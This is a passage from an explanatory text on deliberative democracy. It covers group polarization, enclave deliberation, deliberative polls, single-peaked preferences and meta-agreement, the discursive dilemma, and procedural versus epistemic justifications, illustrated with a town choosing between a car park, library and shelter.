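| Ann | 1, 2, 3 | 7 | +2 |
| Ben | 3, 4 | 7 | +1 |
| Carol | 1, 4, 5, 6 | 7 | +3 |
| Each of them, after talking | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 7 | +5 |

The three residents' average rose from 2 to 5, which is higher than where any of them started. Nobody lied or bullied anyone, and each responded sensibly to arguments they hadn't heard before, but the discussion moved them further from the balanced position of zero. A fourth resident who knew the five missing arguments could have brought them all back to it.

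Repetition can worsen polarization. Sunstein notes that people may find an argument weighty simply because others keep making it. If the three residents counted every mention as a new argument, they would hear nine for the car park and three against, and end at +6.

Real groups don't share everything they know. In one experiment Sunstein describes, groups of three had to choose a marketing manager from three candidates. The researchers made one candidate the best match for the job but gave each member only part of the information. Almost none of the groups chose that candidate. Members tended to share good points about the eventual winner and bad points about the losers, and kept the rest to themselves. The groups that met online were especially biased.

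The other cause is social comparison. People want to see themselves, and be seen by others, as holding an admirable position. A woman who thinks of herself as a firm supporter of local shops may find at a traders' meeting that she is one of the milder people there, and take a stronger position to match the others. In experiments on risk, people who learned the others' positions without hearing any arguments still shifted about half as far as people who held a discussion. This fits social comparison, but Sunstein points out that the participants may have treated the others' positions as evidence about the right answer.

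Group identity strengthens polarization, at least in some settings. One experiment varied whether participants worked at computers in separate rooms or sat facing one another, and whether the researchers stressed that participants belonged to a group. Opinions polarized most when participants couldn't see each other and the researchers stressed group membership. When participants sat face to face, stressing membership made no significant difference.

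### Liberals and conservatives in Colorado

*What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie, 2007) studied political discussion among 63 citizens of Colorado. Groups from Boulder, a mostly liberal city, and groups from Colorado Springs, a mostly conservative one, discussed global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. The liberals became more liberal on all three issues, and the conservatives became more conservative.

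Opinions in the two cities moved further apart, while opinions within each group became more alike. For example, three people in one city might rate a policy 6, 7 and 8 out of 10 before discussion and all rate it 8 afterward, while three in the other city rate it 2, 3 and 4 before and all rate it 2 afterward. The gap between the two averages would grow from 4 to 6, and the disagreement within each group would disappear.

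Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie (2010) stress in a later article, *When Deliberation Produces Extremism*, that even anonymous statements of opinion became more extreme and more uniform. The participants therefore weren't just saying what their companions wanted to hear, and a secret ballot would have recorded the shift. But the groups were all like-minded, so the experiment can't show how far the same people would have moved in mixed groups.

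### Reasons that nobody opposes

Members of a like-minded group already agree, so a demand can pass through the deliberative filter without anyone having to defend it. Suppose the town's fifteen contemptuous residents meet in a pub before the town meeting. One says that shelters bring crime, four others repeat it, and nobody asks for figures. They may go home believing that the claim stood up to discussion.

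Discussion can strengthen the preferences it is meant to filter out. Sunstein cites research in which researchers asked white Americans whether white racism was responsible for the conditions Black people faced in American cities. People already inclined to prejudice answered more negatively after talking with one another, while people not inclined to it answered more positively.

Some arguments also have an advantage because they are easier to make. In a study of mock juries, discussion generally raised the damages jurors wanted a company to pay, even in groups that started with low figures. Most law students the researchers asked agreed that it was easier to argue for a higher award than a lower one. At the town meeting, "we have to protect our children" may be easier to say than "the risk is very small", regardless of which speaker has the better evidence.

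Elster worries about "groupthink", the psychologist Irving Janis's name for bias that group members reinforce in one another. If people vote according to their private opinions, some of their random mistakes may cancel out. Groupthink pushes everyone's mistakes in the same direction, so adding up the votes doesn't cancel them out. Elster observes that American town democracy, despite its reputation, sometimes gave rise to witch hunts. He thinks the outcome depends heavily on how institutions structure the discussion, and he doesn't conclude that people should stop talking.

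Conformity is a separate problem from polarization, because a conformist moves to where the majority already is, whereas a polarizing group becomes more extreme than it was at the start. Elster would trust a democratic decision more if a minority had voted against it than if it were unanimous. He says a majority might consist entirely of conformists, each of whom would have dissented if there had been a minority to join.

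The psychologist Solomon Asch's experiments suggest how much such a minority can matter. He asked people to say which of three lines matched a fourth, after several of his assistants, posing as participants, had all given an obviously wrong answer. People who normally made mistakes less than 1 percent of the time made them 36.8 percent of the time. If one other person gave the right answer, mistakes fell by three-quarters. The participants exchanged no reasons, and people make far fewer of these mistakes when they can answer privately, so a discussion followed by a secret ballot should be less vulnerable to this pressure. But a dissenter can have this effect only if people know she exists, and a language model that overstates a group's agreement could hide her.

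A lone dissenter may also affect judges. Sunstein discusses cases before a federal appeals court in Washington in which the judges' political backgrounds suggested hostility to a government agency. Panels with judges appointed by presidents of both parties upheld the agency 62 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for panels whose judges were all appointed by presidents of one party. He thinks polarization is a reasonable explanation, though he admits the figures don't prove it. The judge from the other side might have changed her colleagues' minds, or they might have wanted to avoid a public dissent.

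### Like-minded groups that moderated

The Finnish study *Does Enclave Deliberation Polarize Opinions?* (Grönlund, Herne and Setälä 2015) found that like-minded groups don't always polarize. The researchers used a survey to identify people with permissive or restrictive attitudes to immigration, and in the spring of 2012 randomly assigned them to like-minded or mixed groups. The groups discussed immigration under the norms and procedures of a minipublic. People with anti-immigrant attitudes became more tolerant even when everyone else in their group shared those attitudes. Participants in the two kinds of group learned about the same amount.

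Grönlund and colleagues conclude that deliberative norms can reduce the harm done by like-minded discussion. But the result may have arisen because tolerant arguments are easier to make in front of researchers, much as arguments for higher damages are easier to make in a jury room. Another Finnish experiment tested the rules more directly by comparing like-minded groups that had a facilitator and discussion rules with like-minded groups that had neither. The 187 participants, all Finnish speakers, discussed the status of the Swedish language in Finland. Groups without a facilitator and rules tended to polarize, and having both reduced that tendency.

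It is hard to predict which people will move towards the extremes. Lindell, Bächtiger and colleagues (2017), in *What drives the polarisation and moderation of opinions?*, re-examined the immigration experiment and found no difference in social background, thinking or emotions between those who became more extreme and those who became more moderate. They also object to the usual assumption that moderation is desirable and polarization suspect.

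### Mixed groups and balanced information

Fishkin's deliberative polls bring together people who disagree, and their opinions don't consistently polarize. In a British poll, the share who thought that sending more offenders to prison was an effective way to prevent crime fell from 57 to 38 percent. In an American poll, support for making divorce harder rose from 36 to 57 percent. But some majorities grew, as the theory of group polarization would predict. Support for putting more legal pressure on fathers to pay child support, for example, rose from 70 to 85 percent.

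The best-known recent test is America in One Room, which brought more than 500 registered voters together in 2019 for a long weekend of discussion on five national issues. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (2021), by Fishkin and three co-authors, reports that Republicans and Democrats moved closer together on policy and came to dislike each other less. A comparison group answered the same questions without attending, so the news that month is unlikely to have caused the changes. A follow-up about a year later found that the participants' voting differed significantly from the comparison group's. That suggests a lasting effect, but it doesn't show that the two parties' policy views stayed closer together.

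This doesn't contradict the Colorado result, because the two events differed in many ways. Sunstein (2000), in *Deliberative Trouble?*, lists four features that separate deliberative polls from the experiments on polarization. Participants receive balanced written materials, a moderator runs the discussion, the groups are mixed, and they don't have to agree on a verdict. He also describes an experiment that tested mixing alone, in which groups of six contained three people from each of two opposed camps. The groups moved towards the middle, most on obscure facts and least on familiar public questions such as capital punishment.

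| Feature | How it might limit polarization | What the evidence shows |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced materials | They supply arguments that nobody in the group would have raised | Deliberative polls combine them with the other three features, so their separate effect is unclear |
| Moderator and rules | Dissenters get a turn and others have to answer them | Like-minded Finnish groups polarized less with both |
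| Mixed membership | Members supply each other's missing arguments | Evenly divided groups moved towards the middle, but anti-immigrant Finns moderated without mixing |
| No group verdict | Nobody has to sign up to a shared position | People can polarize without one, so dropping the verdict isn't enough |

Sunstein expects balanced materials to shrink large majorities, because they give both sides' arguments equal space whatever people thought beforehand. In the car park example, a leaflet listing all twelve arguments would bring everyone to zero, which is right because the arguments were equally good. But if only two of the six objections had been sound, the same leaflet would have made the case against the car park look stronger than it was. Whoever writes the materials therefore has much influence over the result.

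### The case for enclaves

Polarization sometimes moves people in the right direction. Sunstein thinks it probably helped the antislavery movement, and he lists feminism, the civil rights movement and religious conservatism among the causes that enclaves may have made possible. Mansbridge, who may have been the first to use the term "enclave deliberation", argued in 1994 that a just society needs protected enclaves. People with low status tend to have less influence in mixed groups, so a claim they could have worked out among themselves may never come up there.

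Suppose the people who sleep rough in a town start meeting for breakfast at a church. Each of them has been soaked with water and put it down to bad luck. When they compare notes, they find that the council's contractor has hosed people at four different buildings, which suggests that somebody ordered it. A pollster would record their growing anger as polarization, but they have also discovered something the town needs to know.

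The same breakfasts could also mislead the people who attend them. If someone says that library supporters are really trying to drive the homeless out of town, and no supporter is there to reply, everybody may believe it by the third week. Sunstein gives Nazism and hate groups as examples of where enclaves can lead. He also warns against treating a new, confident and widely shared opinion as proof that a group has seen the truth about its situation, since polarization also produces confidence and agreement. The size of a shift in opinion doesn't show whether it was justified, so an outsider has to examine the group's reasons.

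Mixed assemblies also have a bias. Sunstein argues that they tend to protect existing practices, because they weaken the resolve that marginalized groups would have developed on their own. He therefore wants like-minded people to deliberate in enclaves and later meet people who disagree with them. He thinks enclaves do the most serious damage when they are almost completely isolated.

His proposal requires someone to decide which opposing views an enclave has to hear. A group discussing affirmative action, he says, doesn't need to listen to a defence of slavery. He believes people can often tell which views are reasonable before they know which is right. Mouffe would reply that what counts as reasonable is itself in dispute.

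### When an enclave helps the wider discussion

An enclave adds most to a later public discussion if its members know things the public hasn't heard, as the breakfast group's members do. The town's shopkeepers already speak at every meeting, so meeting separately would probably add few new arguments and make them more sure of the ones they have.

How a group runs its discussion also matters. The Finnish results support having rules and a facilitator, and the car park example shows why it helps if someone presents the other side's arguments. Members also need to be able to disagree without feeling they have to leave. Suppose five members hold positions 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, where 5 is the most extreme. If the two mildest leave, the average rises from 3 to 4 although nobody has changed their mind, and those who remain will hear fewer objections. Sunstein suspects that a group that keeps meeting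 will keep becoming more extreme until something from outside interrupts it, though he knew of no study that had tested this. If he is right, members should meet opponents early, before they come to treat a provisional view as a condition of belonging to the group.

The members' freedom to use their own judgement at the public meeting may matter most. Sunstein recalls that the framers of the American Bill of Rights refused to give constituents a right to instruct their representatives how to vote, because representatives were supposed to consult people from other states before deciding. The breakfast group faces a similar choice. If it sends two delegates with orders to accept nothing except the shelter, they can't accept when the librarian offers to open the reading room at night. If it sends them with a list of the soakings and lets them use their judgement, the council learns what its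 contractor has been doing, and the delegates can find out whether the library's supporters want the group gone.

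## How filtered preferences become a decision

Suppose the town has done what deliberative theorists ask. The people who sleep rough have discussed their experiences with one another and then met the shopkeepers, a facilitator has given everyone a turn to speak, and several residents have changed their minds. They still disagree about the building, and the council has to sign a contract by Friday.

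### Why people still have to vote

More time for discussion would not always produce agreement, because people can disagree without either side having made a mistake that discussion would expose. List (2002) points out in *Two Concepts of Agreement* that people can agree on every relevant fact and argument about a new industrial development and still disagree about whether its environmental damage matters more than its economic benefits.

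List's (2017) review, *Democratic Deliberation and Social Choice*, contrasts a model in which discussion replaces voting with one in which people talk first and then vote. He thinks only the second is realistic, since very few organizations manage to decide everything by consensus, the Quakers being the usual example of one that does. Even an AI mediator that drafts several versions of a group's statement needs some rule for choosing among them.

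The town still has to combine its residents' rankings, and the majority cycle remained after the clerk struck out the contemptuous ones. Discussion might remove the cycle by changing how residents disagree, even if they don't come to agree.

### The median resident

The cycle would disappear if the residents' rankings became single-peaked along one shared line. *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* describes this condition as the absence of valleys, meaning that a plot of how highly a person ranks each option along the line never falls and then rises. With three options, a ranking fits the line unless it puts the middle option last.

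Suppose the residents at the town meeting come to see their choice as being about how much the building should help people in need. The shelter would help them most and the car park least, with the library in between because it gives people somewhere warm to sit during the day. The 35 residents who rank the car park first, then the library, then the shelter already fit this scale, and so do the 32 who put the library first. The 33 who put the shelter first don't, because they rank the library below the car park. After the librarian describes who uses the reading room in January, they move the library above the car park.

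| Contest | Before the meeting | After the meeting |
|---|---|---|
| Library v. car park | 32–68 | 65–35 |
| Library v. shelter | 67–33 | 67–33 |
| Shelter v. car park | 65–35 | 65–35 |

The library now beats both alternatives head to head, although nobody has changed their first choice. The council has to count more than first choices to see this. Otherwise, the car park would still win with 35 votes, even though the other 65 residents now rank it last.

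The economist Duncan Black proved in 1948 that this works generally. If people are lined up by their favourite option, the favourite of the median person, the one in the middle, will beat or tie with every other option. In the town, the 50th and 51st residents both favour the library. The 65 people whose favourite is the library or the shelter prefer the library to the car park, and the 67 whose favourite is the library or the car park prefer the library to the shelter. With an odd number of voters, the whole majority ranking is also free of cycles. With an even number, the two people in the middle may have different favourites, and those options can tie.

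Black's theorem is consistent with Arrow's because it drops Arrow's requirement that a voting rule work for every possible combination of rankings. Single-peakedness also removes an incentive to vote dishonestly. A car park supporter is already on one side of the median, so exaggerating his view doesn't move the median. He could move it only by pretending to be on the other side, which would push the result away from what he wants.

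### Agreeing about what the disagreement is

The people at the meeting reached what List calls meta-agreement, which is agreement on what the issue is about rather than on what to do. He suggests that discussion could produce it in three steps. People settle on a common scale for thinking about the choice, agree where each option falls on it, and then each rank the options by how close they are to their own favourite.

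*Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy* (List, Luskin and colleagues, 2013) illustrates this with electricity. People discussing power stations might come to see the choice as a trade-off between cost and the environment. They learn that coal is cheap and dirty, gas is cleaner but more expensive, and wind is cleaner and more expensive still. Someone who cares most about the environment then ranks wind first, gas second and coal third. Her neighbour may rank them in the opposite order, but both now see the choice as the same trade-off.

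Hundreds of people are unlikely to fit one line perfectly, so List and colleagues measure how close they come. They find the line that fits the most people and divide the number it fits by the size of the group. Before the meeting, the best line for the town had the car park in the middle, because only 32 of the 100 residents ranked it last. That line fitted the other 68, giving a score of 0.68. The lowest possible score with three options and no ties is two-thirds, so the town was close to the worst case. The minimum is one-third for four options and two-fifteenths for five.

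A group can avoid cycles without a perfect score. List cites studies from around 1970 which found that a consistent majority ranking is likely even if only 75 percent of people, or somewhat fewer, have preferences that fit the same line.

### What happened in the Deliberative Polls

List and colleagues applied this measure to nine of Fishkin's Deliberative Polls, in which people ranked options on thirteen issues before and after a weekend of discussion. The issues included how Texas utilities should supply electricity, whether towns around New Haven, Connecticut, should share property-tax revenue, and whether Australia should become a republic. The average score rose by 0.101.

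The rise depended on how much public attention the issue had already received, which List and colleagues call its salience. They also grouped participants by how many factual questions each answered correctly at the end, though only ten of the thirteen issues had enough questions for this.

| Salience of the issue | Issues | Average change | Change among the better informed | Change among the less informed |
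|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 7 | +0.141 | +0.209 | +0.133 |
| Moderate | 3 | +0.116 | +0.130 | +0.103 |
| High | 3 | −0.006 | +0.081 | −0.106 |

The largest rise, from 0.515 to 0.803, was on sharing tax revenue in New Haven. Few people had thought about this issue before, and the options had a natural order, from full local control to compulsory sharing. On the three prominent issues (the Australian republic, the British monarchy and New Haven's airport), discussion made no difference on average. List and colleagues expected this, since people who have argued about an issue for years may already see it in similar terms. These issues also had only three options each, which left less room for improvement, but the pattern remained when the researchers adjusted for that.

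Among less informed Australians, the score fell from 0.860 to 0.682. The line that fitted most people had changed during the weekend. The option in the middle was a directly elected president beforehand and a president chosen by parliament afterwards. Many less informed participants still fitted the old line, so their score on the new one was lower.

The score can rise without more people agreeing on a first choice. In one Texas poll, 103 of the 149 participants with a recorded first choice initially favoured wind or solar power. After deliberation, 115 of 224 favoured energy conservation, 65 favoured wind or solar, and the rest were divided between new fossil-fuel plants and buying power from elsewhere. First choices became more varied, yet the score rose from 0.405 to 0.556. Agreement on a first choice increased on only four of the thirteen issues.

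An experiment within the New Haven poll makes it more likely that the discussion caused the change. Half the participants discussed the airport first and half discussed tax revenue first. In each half, the improvement on tax revenue came largely or entirely while that half was discussing it.

The evidence about knowledge is less secure, because nobody assigned people at random to learn more. Those who finished well informed may have been better at seeing patterns from the start. List and colleagues also consider a shallower explanation, in which people copy the ranking of a politician they trust. If the politicians' rankings fit one line, their followers' will too, even if nobody has thought about cost and pollution. The larger rise among informed participants counts against copying as the full explanation, but doesn't rule it out.

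Before the discussion began, all thirteen issues already had an option that could beat or tie with every other. The polls therefore show that discussion can make rankings more orderly, which should make cycles less likely, but not that it eliminated one. In many votes, a cycle may be unlikely even without discussion. Cycles are most likely when every possible ranking is equally common, and List reports that in a large electorate even slight departures from that balance usually make a cycle very unlikely.

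### Who chooses the line

The town's residents could instead have agreed that the choice of building was about how busy the town centre should be at night. The shelter would be in use until morning, the car park until midnight and the library until five in the afternoon. Or they could have agreed that it was about running costs. The car park would pay for itself, a charity would cover part of the shelter's bill, and the library would cost the most. If everyone keeps their first choice and adjusts the rest of their ranking to fit the agreed line, these are the results.

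| What the issue is about | Option in the middle | Who changes their ranking | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serving people in need | Library | The 33 who put the library last | Library |
| Activity at night | Car park | The 32 who put the car park last | Car park |
| Running costs | Shelter | The 35 who put the shelter last | Shelter |

No option has a majority of first choices, so whichever one is in the middle is the median resident's favourite. A chair who can decide what the discussion is about can therefore decide what the town builds. Under the original cycle, someone could do the same by choosing the order of the votes. Controlling the outcome through framing is harder, because residents have to find the frame convincing and anyone may propose another, but the two losing frames will not appear on the ballot paper as losing options do. *Eliciting Single-Peaked Preferences Using Comparison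 Queries* describes choosing the issue to make people's preferences single-peaked as a debatable technique.

A neutral formula would not settle the matter either. The working paper *Group deliberation and the transformation of judgments* (List 2007) models a discussion in which the group finds the line that already fits the most people, and everyone else then changes their ranking as little as possible to fit it. In the town, that line has the car park in the middle, since it fits 68 residents while the line about need fits 67. That difference of one resident would have given the town a car park instead of a library. List offers the model as a possible description of how opinions change, but it would be a poor way to decide what a homeless shelter is about.

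People may also reasonably judge an issue by more than one consideration. Suppose residents care about both need and cost, and the three options are plotted on a map with need on one axis and cost on the other. If the options form a triangle, each of the six possible rankings suits someone at some position on the map, and the town's original cycle can return. Other conditions can prevent cycles even when the options don't fit along a single line. Amartya Sen showed that it is enough if, among any three options, there is one that nobody ranks first, one that nobody ranks second, or one that nobody ranks last. This condition is easier to satisfy than single-peakedness, but List observes that it is harder to explain why discussion would produce it.

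Ottonelli and Porello (2012) argue in *On the elusive notion of meta-agreement* that meta-agreement demands more than its supporters admit. People who say that the issue is "need" must also mean the same thing by it and agree on how well each option serves it. They also need a value at the other end of the line, such as trade, and have to accept that more of one means less of the other. Political arguments are often about these matters. For example, feminists, libertarians and conservatives may all appeal to gender equality but disagree about whether compulsory maternity leave promotes it.

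Full agreement on a policy can be easier to reach than meta-agreement, because people may support the policy for different reasons. The anglers and parents who both wanted a cleaner river didn't need to think about rivers in the same way. Ottonelli and Porello add that meta-agreement turns differences into oppositions. For example, a resident who likes libraries because she likes books is described as a moderate on homelessness.

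They also worry about how others will treat someone whose ranking doesn't fit. Suppose a resident wants the shelter most but prefers the parking revenue to the library, because letting people in at nine and putting them out at five would let townspeople feel they had done something. The economist Jonathan Aldred raised cases of this kind, in which someone prefers both extremes to the middle. On the three-step account, she is being irrational if she has agreed that the issue is need and still ranks the options this way. But she has a good reason, which the others may learn only by asking about her ranking.

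These objections are stronger against the claim that people must come to think alike than against the statistical finding. List himself stresses that rankings can happen to fit one line even when people think about the issue quite differently. The polls measured only the rankings, so they can't show how many participants thought about it in the same way.

### Discussion that leaves or creates a cycle

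Discussion can also create a cycle. Suppose the 33 shelter supporters had at first ranked the library second, so that the library would have won. At the meeting they learn that the library bars anyone carrying bedding, whereas people could sleep in their cars on the lower level of the car park. They reasonably move the car park up to second place, everyone else keeps their old ranking, and the cycle appears. The residents are now better informed but no longer have a majority decision. The political theorist David van Mill argued more generally that free and equal discussion may lead to any outcome, and that rules strict enough to guarantee a stable result may leave people less free and equal.

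*Nature and statistics of majority rankings in a dynamical model of preference aggregation* (2007) reports a computer simulation in which agents adjusted their rankings to match the majority of those whose rankings were already close to theirs, and then voted. When agents responded only to their nearest neighbours, cycles were as common as without any interaction. Cycles became much rarer when agents responded to a wider range of others, but the agents also herded and fewer different rankings survived. The agents exchanged no reasons, so conformity alone made cycles rarer. Cycles can therefore become rarer even when discussion is of the kind Elster distrusts.

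Another model concerns honesty. List describes three jurors who must be unanimous to convict, each of whom has one private clue about whether the defendant is guilty. Two of them would convict only if all three clues pointed to guilt, and the third would convict if even one did. The third juror's clue can make a difference only if the other two both have clues pointing to guilt, and in that case he wants a conviction whatever his own clue is. So he does best to say that his clue points to guilt even if it doesn't, and the others can't learn anything from what he says.

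People sometimes have less reason to mislead each other under majority rule than under unanimity. This complicates the case for unanimity, which gave outnumbered women a more equal share of the talking in the American experiment. The problem is smaller if jurors can show one another their evidence, because in the model nobody can check what the others report.

### Agreeing on the reasons and rejecting the conclusion

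So far the residents have voted on what to build. A group that has to give people reasons for its decisions must also decide which reasons it accepts, and majority voting on those reasons can go wrong even when each question has only two possible answers.

Suppose three councillors have to decide whether the council owes compensation to Terry, who went to hospital after the contractor hosed the steps. They agree that it does if and only if the contractor's water caused his illness and the contractor was following the council's instructions.

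| | Did the water cause it? | Was he following instructions? | Does the council owe compensation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Councillor Adams | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Councillor Byrne | Yes | No | No |
| Councillor Clarke | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The council is inconsistent even though each councillor is consistent. It accepts that its instructions led to Terry's illness and that this would entitle him to compensation, yet it refuses to pay. Theorists call this the discursive dilemma. The council has already rejected any reason it could give Terry for refusing.

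The council could vote only on the two premises and draw the conclusion from them. Terry would then get his money, although two of the three councillors think he shouldn't. If the council votes only on the conclusion, he gets nothing. The philosopher Philip Pettit prefers voting on the premises because the group can then give reasons for what it does. But this overrides the majority against paying, and people can disagree about which propositions are the premises. Voting on the premises also gives Byrne a reason to lie. If she says that the water didn't cause the illness, the majority on that question flips and the council refuses to pay, as she thinks it should.

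Further discussion may solve the problem if it changes someone's mind. Clarke might read the hospital report and accept that the water was to blame, and the council would then vote to pay under either method. But the councillors can't solve it simply by deferring to the majority on each question. All three would then hold the same inconsistent views as the council, believing that the water caused the illness, that the contractor was following instructions, and that the council owes nothing.

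### Why people can't revise one judgement at a time

List asks whether any way of revising one's judgements in light of other people's opinions avoids this problem. He treats a discussion as a rule that takes everyone's initial judgements and returns their final ones, and he sets five seemingly modest conditions on this rule.

1. The discussion can start from any combination of judgements, provided each person's are consistent and complete.
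2. Each person also ends with consistent and complete judgements.
3. If everyone agrees about everything at the start, they still do at the end.
4. Nobody's initial judgements are always irrelevant to her own final ones.
5. Each person's final judgement on a question depends only on what people initially thought about that question. For some sets of questions, the way it depends on them must also be the same for every question.

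List proved that when the questions are connected, as the councillors' are, only one rule satisfies all five conditions, and under that rule nobody ever changes her mind. A version of the theorem covers rankings of three or more options.

The proof applies an earlier theorem about voting to each councillor separately. For Clarke, the rule takes all three councillors' initial judgements and produces one consistent set, his final judgements, as a voting method would. The theorem shows that, given the other conditions, the only such method is to copy the same person's initial judgements every time. If Clarke always copied another councillor, such as Adams, his own initial judgements would never affect his final ones, which the fourth condition forbids. He must therefore always keep his own initial judgements, and the same reasoning applies to the other two.

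People do change their minds, so we have to drop at least one condition. List considers each in turn. A group could drop the first if its members already agreed enough at the start, but people usually deliberate because they disagree. If we relax the second so that people may end up undecided, each person keeps only those of her judgements that a fixed circle of peers all share, and she never gains a new one. The third is very mild, and dropping it doesn't help under slightly stronger assumptions about the questions. Without the fourth, people may copy fixed opinion leaders, which might be sensible if the leader is an expert.

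List concludes that the fifth condition is the best one to give up. He is surely right, because people who reason well don't treat connected questions separately. Clarke, for example, should reconsider whether the council owes compensation once he changes his view of what caused the illness. The shelter supporters changed how they ranked the library against the car park because of what they thought about need. The condition also resembles Arrow's requirement that a group rank any two options only by how its members rank those two.

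Giving it up makes manipulation possible. When people use the majority's view on one question to settle their view on another, someone can mislead them about the first to change their answer to the second, as Byrne might. The order in which a group considers questions can also matter, so a clever chair may influence the views people end up with. List describes this as a choice between a discussion that changes nothing and one that people can manipulate. How much they will manipulate it depends on their motives, which the theorem doesn't cover.

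The theorem also assumes that initial opinions fully determine final ones. In a real meeting, the hospital report may change Clarke's mind even though it played no part in anyone's initial opinions. List accepts that discussion may be less predictable than in his model, but warns that adding more information does not automatically avoid the result.

### A coherent decision can still be unjust

These conditions don't require preferences to be decent. Suppose the residents had spent the meeting arguing about how thoroughly to keep homeless people out of the town centre. The car park would keep them out best, the library would let them in by day and the shelter would let them stay. This is the order the options take when arranged by how well they serve people in need, but reversed. The same rankings would fit it, so Black's theorem would still apply and the library would win by the same margins.

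The fifteen contemptuous residents ranked the car park first, the library second and the shelter last. That ranking was already single-peaked, so they didn't have to change it to fit the line. The shelter's supporters had to change theirs for the cycle to disappear. A researcher measuring the town's progress towards a coherent majority would have counted the fifteen as contributing to it.

The median option is also sometimes less attractive than it looks. List and colleagues suggest that people can see it as a compromise, and in many disputes they can. But if a country's voters are choosing between segregating everything, segregating only schools and segregating nothing, their preferences may be perfectly single-peaked and the median voter may want only schools segregated. The stability of that result would be worse for the children in those schools, because no manipulation of the agenda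 could overturn it.

A town can check whether contempt decided its vote if it somehow knows which residents hold that contempt. Removing the fifteen residents' rankings of the shelter still leaves the library ahead of the shelter by 52 to 33, so their contempt did not decide the result. If all 35 car park supporters had ranked the shelter last out of contempt, removing those rankings would have put the shelter ahead by 33 to 32. The ballots and the coherent majority for the library would have been the same in both cases.

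## Better decisions or fair treatment as the justification for filtering

A town can filter its preferences through deliberation and reach a coherent majority but still build the wrong thing, or build the right thing after a meeting that treated some residents badly. Anyone who defends the filter therefore has to say what it is for. The procedural justification is that deliberation gives fair treatment to the people who must obey the result. The epistemic justification is that deliberation tends to produce better decisions, judged by a standard that doesn't depend on how the town made them.

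On the procedural view, the town owes a justification to everyone who has to live under its decision. Contempt must be filtered out because nobody could offer it to a homeless resident as a reason she might accept. That holds even if the contemptuous residents pick the best plan. Suppose the car park would revive the town centre and pay for two shelters elsewhere. The council would still wrong homeless residents if it built the car park out of contempt for them.

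On the epistemic view, deliberation should filter out contempt because contempt is a bad guide. The strength of some residents' dislike is no evidence of how many people need beds or how many shoppers come by car. Courts exclude rumours for a similar reason. The filter should also catch mistakes that offend nobody, such as a false traffic figure that everyone accepts.

David Estlund (1997), in *Beyond Fairness and Deliberation*, requires only that the standard be logically independent of the procedure people actually used. It can be what equals would agree to in an ideal discussion, since a real meeting may reach a different answer. He therefore reads Cohen, whose ideal procedure is a model for real ones, as an epistemic theorist. According to Estlund (1993), in *Who's Afraid of Deliberative Democracy?*, David Gauthier takes the opposite view of constitutional politics, that the outcome is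 just solely because of the procedure that produced it.

### If fairness is all that matters, why not flip a coin?

Estlund says that when people want different things, "nothing could be fairer" than flipping a coin. It would also take less time than the town's five-hour meeting. If the residents still think a coin flip is a bad way to decide where people will sleep this winter, they must want something besides fairness.

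They might answer that everyone should at least be heard first. Estlund then imagines tossing the coin after the discussion, with an equal chance for every option that still has a supporter. If 99 residents have come round to the shelter and one still wants the car park, each option gets a 50 percent chance. In one way this is fairer than a vote, because an unpopular view has the same chance as a popular one. But it ignores whatever the 99 have learned, and a resident who objects for that reason is already making an epistemic argument.

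Peter (2008), in *Pure Epistemic Proceduralism*, replies that deliberation, unlike a coin toss, shapes people's preferences and the political agenda as well as selecting an outcome. This is a good answer to tossing a coin instead of holding a meeting, but a weaker one to tossing it afterwards, once the residents have formed their preferences and settled the options.

Proceduralists do better to deny that fairness means equal chances. A homeless resident who asks why she must sleep outside wants a reason, and a coin toss gives everyone an equal chance without providing one. In *Is the Ideal of a Deliberative Democracy Coherent?*, the philosopher Cristina Lafont takes deliberative fairness to mean equal opportunities to shape or contest the public justification of a decision, rather than equal influence over the result.

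Estlund would then ask what makes one justification better than another. If the procedure gives better reasons more influence, they must be better by some standard independent of the procedure, which is what the proceduralist had tried to exclude. She can admit this and still keep her main point, which is about why the standard matters. The town owes the homeless resident a good reason because it is going to make her obey its decisions, whether or not looking for one improves them.

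### If correctness is all that matters, why not let experts decide?

Suppose a housing officer, a doctor and an economist would make better decisions about a building than its residents nine times out of ten. Someone who cares only about good decisions should apparently let those three decide. Estlund's *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority* acknowledges the worry that an epistemic view of politics will give power to a wise elite.

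He answers that experts may exist without having any right to rule. He accepts a liberal requirement that the case for political authority be acceptable to all reasonable citizens. Reasonable citizens will disagree about who is morally wise and about which qualifications would show it. The doctor knows more than most people about exposure to cold, but residents can reasonably doubt that she knows more about what they owe one another.

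Lafont objects to an earlier version of this argument on the grounds that physicists don't hold a referendum to identify good physicists. Only someone who already believes that a community must authorize its rulers would require an expert to prove herself to the whole community, so the requirement is democratic rather than epistemic. Lafont would rather state this democratic requirement openly. A patient may agree that her doctor knows best, but the doctor still needs her consent because the patient takes the risk. Similarly, the three experts would need the residents' authorization even if everyone recognized their expertise.

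The comparison shows that the residents have a right to be asked, but not what to do when they disagree. Each patient can accept or refuse her own operation, but the town can't build a car park only for those who consent to it.

### What the jury theorem promises

Epistemic democrats draw on Condorcet's jury theorem, which concerns a question with two possible answers, one of them right. If each voter is more likely than not to choose the right answer, and the voters judge independently, a majority is more likely to be right than a single voter. As the number of voters grows, the majority's chance of being right approaches certainty.

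Suppose three councillors have to judge whether closing the car park would cut the town centre's trade by more than a tenth, and each independently has a 60 percent chance of being right. The chance that all three are right is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or 21.6 percent. The chance that exactly two are right is 3 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4, or 43.2 percent. The majority is therefore right 64.8 percent of the time. With 101 such voters, the majority would be right about 98 percent of the time, but if each had only a 40 percent chance, it would be right about 2 percent of the time.

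Discussion can help by making each voter more competent. For example, a shopkeeper might bring his till receipts and raise everyone's chance of being right to 70 percent. Discussion can also do harm by leading everyone to make the same mistake. At worst, all the voters adopt the opinion of one persuasive speaker who is right 70 percent of the time, so the group is right only 70 percent of the time too.

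| How people judge | Majority of 3 is right | Majority of 101 is right |
|---|---|---|
| Independently, before discussion (60% each) | 64.8% | About 98% |
| Independently, after discussion (70% each) | 78.4% | Almost 100% |
| All copying one speaker, after discussion (70%) | 70% | 70% |

The three councillors gain from talking even if they end up copying the speaker, but the 101 voters lose a great deal if they do the same. If the voters followed the same speaker on more than about 7 percent of questions and judged independently on the rest, they would do worse than if they had never met.

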